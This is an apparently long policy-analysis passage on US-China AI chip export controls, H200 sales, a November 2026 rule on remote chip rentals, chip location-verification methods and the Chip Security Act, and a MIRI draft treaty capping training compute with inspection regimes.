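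Beijing changed its position on H200 purchases more than once. Officials held emergency meetings in December and considered requiring companies to buy a fixed proportion of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January they let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that orders had come in and production was restarting. But by May the buyers had pulled back after receiving government guidance. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

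The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that China's planning ministry approved each purchase separately and wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. Washington still refused by default to license chips for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so putting the chips there satisfied both governments, but the city doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

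In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. At $37,500 a chip, estimated from the price of an eight-chip server in late 2025, that would be about 64,000 chips, which roughly fits the reported deliveries. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

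Bessent told CNBC three days later that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", AsiaOne reports. Few sales had gone through, but Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier.

### Why Beijing might refuse a better chip

Suppose Alibaba needs 50,000 chips. If it buys them from Huawei, it gets slower chips, and its engineers may spend months rewriting software written for Nvidia chips. But Huawei gets revenue and a demanding customer whose feedback helps it improve its next chip. If Alibaba buys H200s instead, it can train better models this year, but Huawei loses that revenue and feedback. Washington could then cut off H200 sales, and Alibaba would have to go back to Huawei, which might be further behind than if it had made the earlier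 sale.

When the administration allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said openly that the purpose was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Rhodium Group argued at the time that this plan conflicted with a basic principle of Chinese policy, which is to avoid relying on an adversary for anything essential. It also pointed out that if Washington relaxes its controls whenever Huawei's chips match the ones it allows, Beijing can obtain better American chips by supporting Huawei.

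Chinese officials also had security reasons for caution. According to *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026), they opened an investigation into the H20 soon after Washington cleared it, which amounted to an import ban. H200s pass through the United States so that they can be tested and the government can collect its 25 percent, and Engadget relays reports that Beijing feared hidden vulnerabilities. American proposals to track exported chips must have increased that fear. The licenses also give American officials a list of the Chinese companies using the chips remotely, which is a modest form of inspection.

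Yet refusing the chips altogether would have hurt Chinese AI developers, who can't get anything as good at home, so Beijing seems to have compromised. CNA cites a July report that companies could buy limited numbers for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, while giving Chinese chips priority for inference, the work of running finished models. According to the same article, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, for over $35 billion. If Beijing allows those orders, it will look more like it is trying to protect the part of the market that Huawei most needs than rejecting American chips in general.

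This weakens Sebastian Mallaby's idea of trading looser chip controls for a safety pact. An American negotiator who offered H200s in return for limits on Chinese models would be offering chips that Beijing has kept waiting in Hong Kong. A promise not to add new restrictions might be worth more to Beijing, because it would give Chinese companies time to build their own supply without tying them more closely to Nvidia. Beijing thought it already had such a promise, lasting until November 2026.

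### The November 2026 rules

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule against renting advanced chips located in other countries to Chinese companies. These companies couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, but they had been remotely using ones in places such as Malaysia. According to The Business Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

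Exporters now need a license to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is far less than a company would use to train a frontier model. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres or by renting through an intermediary. The rule also covers chips already installed, and existing operators have 90 days to get a license.

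BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. Chinese companies can still rent chips in American data centres, and they can use foreign ones for systems that recommend products or videos.

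A press release on BIS's *News and Updates* page made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, reportedly pushed it through. Huang, the most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned days earlier over a scandal that included alleged links to Chinese intelligence, and senators were accusing the Commerce Department of being too lax.

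Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole. BIS now maintains that its controls have forbidden such rentals since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is hard to accept, and for most companies the restriction was new. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and adds that the agency had asked Congress for a law giving it this power.

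It is less clear whether the rule broke the truce. The White House's published list of the Busan terms contains no promise to avoid further chip controls, but The Business Times describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the leaders' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Leaving the promise unwritten had helped both governments avoid an awkward negotiation, but it left them with no text to consult when they disagreed about what the promise covered.

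China had not visibly retaliated by early December. It extended its suspension of the minerals ban a week after the rule came out and a day after Nvidia reinstated Huang. China has reason to wait because its suspension runs out three weeks before foreign data centres must obtain licenses, on about 17 February, so it can see how strictly Washington applies the rule and still threaten to restore the ban. Meanwhile, Washington has opened a separate dispute over excess manufacturing capacity by announcing plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

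### How each government describes the controls

Chinese officials have used much the same language for years. In May 2025, when BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, the commerce ministry condemned "protectionist attempts to contain or isolate other countries", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). After the November 2026 rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong called the policy "technological containment" and attributed it to pressure from Congress and rivalry between departments.

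Much of the November rule can fairly be described as containment. It applies to companies because their headquarters are in China, so a company that trains a model to read X-rays needs a license just as one working for the army would. In the January rule on the H200, BIS also said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

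But a government trying to hold back all of China's AI would hardly have licensed the H200, which was better than any chip Chinese companies could make. Such a government would also have stopped those companies from renting chips in American data centres. Chen argues more convincingly that commercial interest played a part, since the exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over Asian rivals. The 25 percent charge on H200s also brings in money without making the chips any less useful to the Chinese military.

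American officials usually say that the controls protect national security. The customer checks and the ban on military users fit that explanation, but the suspension of the Affiliates Rule fits it poorly. When Kessler announced the rule in September 2025, he said that loopholes had enabled exports that "undermine American national security". About six weeks later, the administration suspended the rule in a trade deal. Trump may have judged that the supply of rare earths mattered more for security than the loophole did. That would be reasonable, but the suspension also showed Beijing that Washington will trade away a security control if it gets enough in return.

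Officials explain the policy more candidly when they talk about staying ahead. BIS justified the H200 sales by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That goal explains why the US would sell China last-generation chips and withhold the newest ones, but it leaves open how good the chips sold to China should be. Selling H200s might keep Huawei weak, but it would also help Chinese labs catch up with American ones. Kessler's hurry to approve sales and Bessent's rule against rentals may reflect different views on how good those chips should be.

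American officials also accuse China of protecting its own chipmakers, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the charge. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese planners had already adopted energy rules in 2024 that technically barred the H20. But American policy did much to encourage this protection. Rhodium Group argues that the chip controls of October 2022 greatly strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. The controls also removed Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market, which helped Huawei more than a tariff could have. Some Chinese companies therefore gain from what their government calls containment. On the day after the November rule came out, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent, while those of Chinese AI developers such as MiniMax fell by more than 6 percent.

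### The accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation

A related dispute concerns the copying of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies could use these exchanges to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. In April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models.

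China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and an attack on China's progress in AI, and its embassy in Washington said China takes intellectual property seriously.

The figures are specific enough to make a blanket denial hard to believe, but they come from a company that competes with the three it accused, and outsiders can't examine the accounts. It is also unclear whether such distillation is legally "theft." Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and using another company's outputs for it may break its terms of service without breaking copyright or trade secret law.

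"Containment" is a poor description of measures that only stop fake accounts, just as it was of Amodei's call for better security at American labs. The term would fit much better if Washington punished a Chinese developer by banning its models, including those the developer had built mostly through its own work.

The two governments could perhaps agree to act against fraudulent accounts, a step that would not limit what either country's labs may build. But most of the burden would fall on China, and a Chinese official who promised to stop industrial-scale distillation would be admitting that it had happened.

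## Tracking the location of exported chips

Once an AI chip leaves the United States, its buyer can resell it, and American officials have few ways to learn whether it has reached China. Many members of Congress therefore want exported chips to include technology that verifies their location. They are trying to stop smuggling, but similar technology might one day help verify an agreement on AI. China's response to the idea in 2025 gives some sense of how a government reacts when its rival designs the verification technology.

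### How a chip can prove where it is

GPS is poorly suited to tracking exported chips because satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends locating a chip by timing how long it takes to reply to a message.

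The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. A server at a known location, called a landmark, then sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. Nobody could have known the number in advance and only that chip should have the key, so a valid signature shows that the chip has just replied. The server times the exchange and halves the result to get the one-way delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the one-way delay is *T* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × *T* km away.

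IAPS worked through two cases using real network delays. In both, a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first, the company installs the chip in Tokyo, and in the second, it secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai.

| Where the chip really is | One-way delay to Osaka | Farthest it could be from Osaka | What the server learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
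| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | It is not in China |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | It could be in China, Japan or much of the rest of Asia |

The true distances are only about 400 km and 1,360 km. The calculated limit is always larger than the real distance because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, so a slow response is only a reason to investigate. A chip in Tokyo with a poor connection might respond as slowly as the one in Shanghai. In the data IAPS used, messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far.

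To fool the server, a smuggler has to make the chip answer faster. Renting a private cable would help, but even a perfectly straight one from Shanghai to Osaka would take 6.8 milliseconds, which is too slow for a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. A radio or laser link could in theory take about 4.5 milliseconds, because signals in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Regulators could allow for this by using 300 in the calculation, but then the result for a chip that really is in Tokyo would only show that it is within 1,400 km of the server, which no longer rules out Shanghai. IAPS thinks this stricter figure would often cast suspicion on chips wrongly, perhaps more than half the time.

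Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could also extract its key. A smuggler could then have an ordinary computer in Tokyo answer the server while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

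Even if nobody cheats, the method shows only that a particular chip is switched on and roughly where it is. It can't show what the chip is computing or who is renting it. Chips stored unpowered in a warehouse can't respond, and Chinese-made chips wouldn't carry the key the method needs. Location checks could help inspectors count the chips covered by a limit on AI training, but they couldn't show whether anyone was breaking the limit.

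The checks would at least be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The paper also describes how physical inspections can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men had allegedly shown inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers they had already shipped. The replicas could not have passed the software checks, which require a chip to sign a random number.

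### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and the Democrat Bill Foster co-sponsored it. An August 2025 version would give the Commerce Department a year to require location verification on advanced chips before export (House Rules Committee, 2025). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration also told officials to explore the technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

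The chip industry opposed it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that of course they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

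Nvidia's products support Foster's view. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed that the software could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggling, Nvidia made the software compulsory for some foreign companies that rent out AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will use it to verify their chips for Commerce Department audits and that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors.

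The bill is close to becoming law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the administration had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, but both chambers still have to vote on this one and Trump has to sign it.

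The final text reportedly lets the Commerce Department accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". An exporter might therefore be able to comply by having people count the chips, without changing the chips. A July 2025 draft had also allowed periodic audits and company certifications.

The bill's supporters insist that it is unrelated to switching chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one. Under that wording, the Commerce Department could not use the bill to order a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has also announced a stricter bill for next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licenses before running. Officials in Beijing who suspect that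 location checks are a first step towards remote control can now cite that announcement.

### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" (hidden ways past a device's security) in its H20 chip. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier, and Washington had recently allowed H20 sales to China. The regulator gave two reasons in its notice, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature".

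The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. It seems to have treated American proposals as a description of existing chips. IAPS had written that its method would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", but also that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggested that a chip could work out its own location and restrict itself. These were ideas for future chips, but a Chinese official who read them would have found American researchers discussing tracking and shutdown as parts of one system.

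Location checks would also have done little to catch smuggled H20s, because the chip was legal in China and finding one there would not have indicated smuggling. According to IAPS, location checks could also help find large groups of chips and roughly estimate the size of the model that someone is training on them, which a Chinese security official would reasonably call spying.

State media made the accusation more dramatic. The day after the summons, People's Daily asked in a commentary how it could trust Nvidia, demanded "convincing security proofs" and declared that "safeguarding cybersecurity is just as important as protecting national territory", as China Media Project reports. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia could shut chips down through a hardware backdoor and reminded readers that they were free not to buy the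 H20, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

Nvidia denied the allegations on the day of the summons. It then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The post argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia did accept monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when it was optional, but fits it less well now that some customers must use it.

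A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, but buyers had reason to take it seriously. In 2023 the same regulator failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a security review that took less than two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. The regulator had not opened such a review of Nvidia, but according to Geopolitechs, one was likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia's explanations were unconvincing.

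The regulator may also have wanted to protect Huawei. Lutnick had made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" only weeks earlier, and a security warning gave those developers a reason to buy Chinese chips instead. Yet the Ministry of State Security had publicly warned about backdoors in foreign chips ten days before the summons, and any security service would worry about a rival's hardware. The regulator probably had both motives. If protecting Huawei mattered most, Nvidia could have lost the sales even with perfect proof that its chips were safe.

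### Which objections a different design could meet

Chinese complaints about tracking combine fears that the chips will be used for spying, that Washington will switch them off, and that China will come to depend on an American supplier.

Open inspection could ease much of the fear of spying. Nvidia could let Chinese engineers read the code for the location check and record every message it sends. The data centre could pass the messages through a Chinese-run gateway that blocks anything except a random number and its signature. Nvidia would have to show its code to a government that also supports its main Chinese competitor, but a small, separate program would reveal little. The engineers still couldn't confirm that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained no other means of spying, but that is true of any foreign chip, with or without a location check. Inspection wouldn't help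 with a secret military data centre, because China would want to hide the location itself.

Remote shutdown is harder to rule out. A location check only has to respond to queries, so its designers could leave out any command that stops the chip. But if Nvidia alone controlled the software updates, it could add such a command later, or the US government could order it to. Putting the check in a separate sealed box with no control over the chip would remove this danger but weaken the evidence, because someone could leave the box in Tokyo and move the chips to Shanghai.

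A jointly built security processor might keep either government from adding a shutdown command alone, if it accepted only updates that both had signed. But each would want to watch the other's engineers and the factory, and the two countries have never made a chip together.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses FlexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip. The paper notes that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because officials could govern the chips remotely. That would help treaty designers, since chips that can't break the rules need less monitoring. But China's regulator summoned Nvidia over much the same kind of remote control.

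No device can remove the danger of depending on foreign chips, which China can escape only by making its own. Even if Chinese engineers took an H20 apart and found it completely harmless, the buyer would still need replacements, repairs and software updates from a company that Washington could forbid to supply them. ThePrint reports that Chinese discussion of the H20 moved quickly from Nvidia's assurances to the danger of relying on foreign technology in critical infrastructure.

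Chinese officials seem to worry most about dependence on American chips. They later let large companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips to train models, while steering other work to Chinese chips. Training is among the most valuable work these companies do, so officials would hardly have allowed Nvidia's chips for it if they had expected them to be used for spying or to suddenly stop working. They may have judged that companies could accept a risk that the army could not, but the policy looks more like rationing than a defense against sabotage.

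Washington could also apply the same checks to chips in American data centres. That would make the arrangement look fairer but wouldn't resolve any of the three fears by itself. American companies already trust Nvidia, so an identical device in Virginia would be poor evidence that one in Shanghai was safe. For the arrangement to be equal, chips in America would also have to respond to Chinese servers.

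Each country's chipmakers could build their own device so that an AI agreement wouldn't depend on an American one. But then the United States would have to trust keys issued by Huawei, which could make undeclared chips without keys. The agreement would also need landmark servers inside China, because only nearby servers can locate a chip with any precision, and IAPS fears that the Chinese military could take them over. It cites research in which an attacker controlling a third of the servers shifted the apparent location by about 700 km.

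### Chinese devices in American data centres

American officials would probably raise at least two of the same objections if China asked to install a device in a US data centre, because they have already raised them about ordinary Chinese goods. In 2024 congressional investigators complained that some Chinese-made port cranes carried cellular modems that the ports had not requested. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese software in internet-connected cars because of what the cars could do, without waiting for proof that anyone had misused one. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that Beijing might disable huge numbers of such cars at once, a risk similar to the one China alleged with the H20.

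An AI data centre is far more sensitive than a port. The FBI would probably treat a sealed Chinese box there as a listening device unless FBI engineers could open it, and Chinese officials would then worry that those engineers had tampered with it. AI companies would fear the theft of their models, which, unlike port cranes, can be copied. Cloud companies would have to explain the device to customers such as banks, hospitals and the Pentagon. They could repeat Nvidia's argument that any built-in control is a permanent weakness that hackers will eventually find.

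Inspectors would meet similar resistance. A Chinese inspector checking serial numbers might learn how an American lab connects its chips, so the lab would want to escort the inspector, cover equipment and keep the visit short. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that, instead of visiting, officials pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. This seems reasonable for a reseller in Malaysia. But an agreement that bound both countries equally might also give Microsoft two days to deliver a chip from Virginia to the Chinese embassy in Washington, and no administration seems likely to defend that in Congress.

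The United States could refuse a Chinese device more easily than China could refuse an American one. US labs don't need Chinese chips, so the United States would lose only the agreement. If Washington made an American device a condition of sale, China would have to accept it or do without the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that using these methods to enforce export controls would also test them for future international agreements. Enforcement probably would test the engineering, since a few years of use would show how often chips that are where they should be fail the check. But it could also make the methods harder for China to accept, because Chinese officials first encountered them as a way to keep chips out of their country. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and then takes up Foster's licensing bill, that impression will be harder to change. Negotiators who want location checks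 in an agreement might do better to start with a new device that Chinese engineers have helped design.

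## Draft treaties with computing limits and inspections

Researchers outside government have written detailed drafts of binding limits on AI. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They define superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at every mental task. They think building it with present methods would lead to human extinction, so their draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They offer the text as an example for negotiators and say its numbers are guesses.

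### What the MIRI draft would require

The main limits apply to the computation used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report with all code and data, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
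| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 further operations on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs much smaller than those used for the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by 2025 about 30 models had each used more than 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. Companies could keep running the models they already had. A technical body set up under the agreement could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

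Enforcement would rely on chips, which are much harder to copy and hide than software. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. An H100 working at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. This threshold is very low compared with the American rule of November 2026 on rented data centres, which starts at about 750 H200s, chips with the same raw speed as H100s.

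Each country would have 120 days to gather its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

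Limits on computation alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too few to require reporting. The draft would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would have to punish people who did banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and work as auditors inside some organisations.

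A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and act only by consensus. If either country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, a search at short notice. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours but would face at most 20 such searches a year. However, the council would have to approve each one, so either government could veto a search of its own territory. Each could also reject individual inspectors.

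The council could respond to a violation by demanding extra monitoring, requiring the country to give up chips, or calling for sanctions. Here too the United States or China could block a decision against itself. But any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act without the council's approval. It could sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, launch a military strike. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action. Countries outside the agreement could face the same attacks, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

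### How inspectors could detect a violation

Inspectors would have to prevent declared chips from being used to break the rules, keep track of new chips and find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as computing limits were lowered. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

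| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Their location and size | In use now |
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from factory and sales records | Suppliers, customers and smuggling routes | Feasible for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Inspectors and cameras | Undeclared chips, and chips that someone has moved or altered | Layout, equipment and possibly military work | Could begin soon |
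| Secure checks of computation | What declared chips have trained or run | Models, code and data, if the protection fails | Mostly unbuilt or untested |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever the witness knows | Could begin soon, but reliability is unclear |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 H100s would probably be easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those under 100 to be hard to find. Yet a cluster of 1,000 could reach the banned 10^24 operations in 12 days.

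A government might also hide a larger cluster on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) was the first serious investigation of how easy such a site would be to detect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the government might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers, and that the company's staff could reveal the site.

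Chip accounting relies on records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. More than 3 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. New chips are easier to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three companies make their high-speed memory. Beijing would also have to let foreigners monitor China's growing chip industry, including the factories it is building to escape American controls.

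Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check. Security features built into a chip could sign a record of the code and data it used. Devices attached to the network could sample traffic between chips. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and see whether they get nearly the same result. Power meters would then help them judge whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

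Power readings are imprecise, and a small error could hide a training run that MIRI's limits ban. In a month, a data centre with 10,000 H100s at half speed performs about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, and a banned run of 10^24 would be only 4 percent of that. Baker and colleagues considered a looser agreement, concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think external sensors best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

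All of these checks involve a company's most valuable secrets. One solution is a jointly guarded computer room. The company would control what left the room, releasing little more than "pass" or "fail", and the inspectors would control the machines inside so that the company couldn't fake the result. Chips can offer similar protection by keeping data encrypted while they work on it, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If the H100's protections failed, replacing 4 million of the chips would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such methods as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

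Using informants to detect violations requires no new technology. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and a government would struggle to keep that many people quiet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering informants' families asylum and paying rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. But a secret project could involve far fewer people, especially now that AI writes most of the code at leading labs.

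Banned research would be the hardest violation to find. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A cluster of eight H100s would also be half the size at which MIRI's draft requires registration, so enforcing the research ban would depend mostly on informants, interviews and spies.

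### Where each government would probably object

The likely objections have to be inferred from how the two governments have behaved on related questions.

A ban on training models with more than 10^24 operations would work more like a freeze than a shared limit that Chinese labs could build up to, because both countries' best models already far exceed it. American companies would keep the better models but could no longer use their advantage in chips to build new ones. Investors in the data centres would object strongly, and Washington would probably agree with them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

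The hawkish American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. It also says arms control, which counts and caps weapons, suits AI poorly because the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. MIRI's draft would restrict several of those inputs, and it would apply to China too. But if inspectors could miss a Chinese cluster of 1,000 chips, China might still speed up while others slowed down.

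Beijing would probably object more to the research limits. Chinese labs have kept close to American ones partly by making their models more efficient, and the draft would restrict much of that work. The limits on better chips could leave Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia for as long as the agreement lasted. Chinese officials who call today's export controls containment would surely say the same of this. In return, China could normally buy AI chips from the United States. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, so Washington could still keep China from building the independent chip supply it seems to want most.

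In the United States, the research limits would probably also face a First Amendment challenge if they banned publishing AI methods. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have let the Supreme Court decide whether such secrecy was constitutional.

Inspections of commercial sites would cover surprisingly small projects. An American university that wanted to run 16 H100s for a little over a week on one model would need written approval from a Chinese official. The technical body's staff could examine the code and data but not copy them, though they could still remember a clever training method. In China, the Ministry of State Security would probably treat American auditors as spies and offers of asylum as recruitment. Scher and colleagues admit that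 paying informants might look like paying people to betray their own countries.

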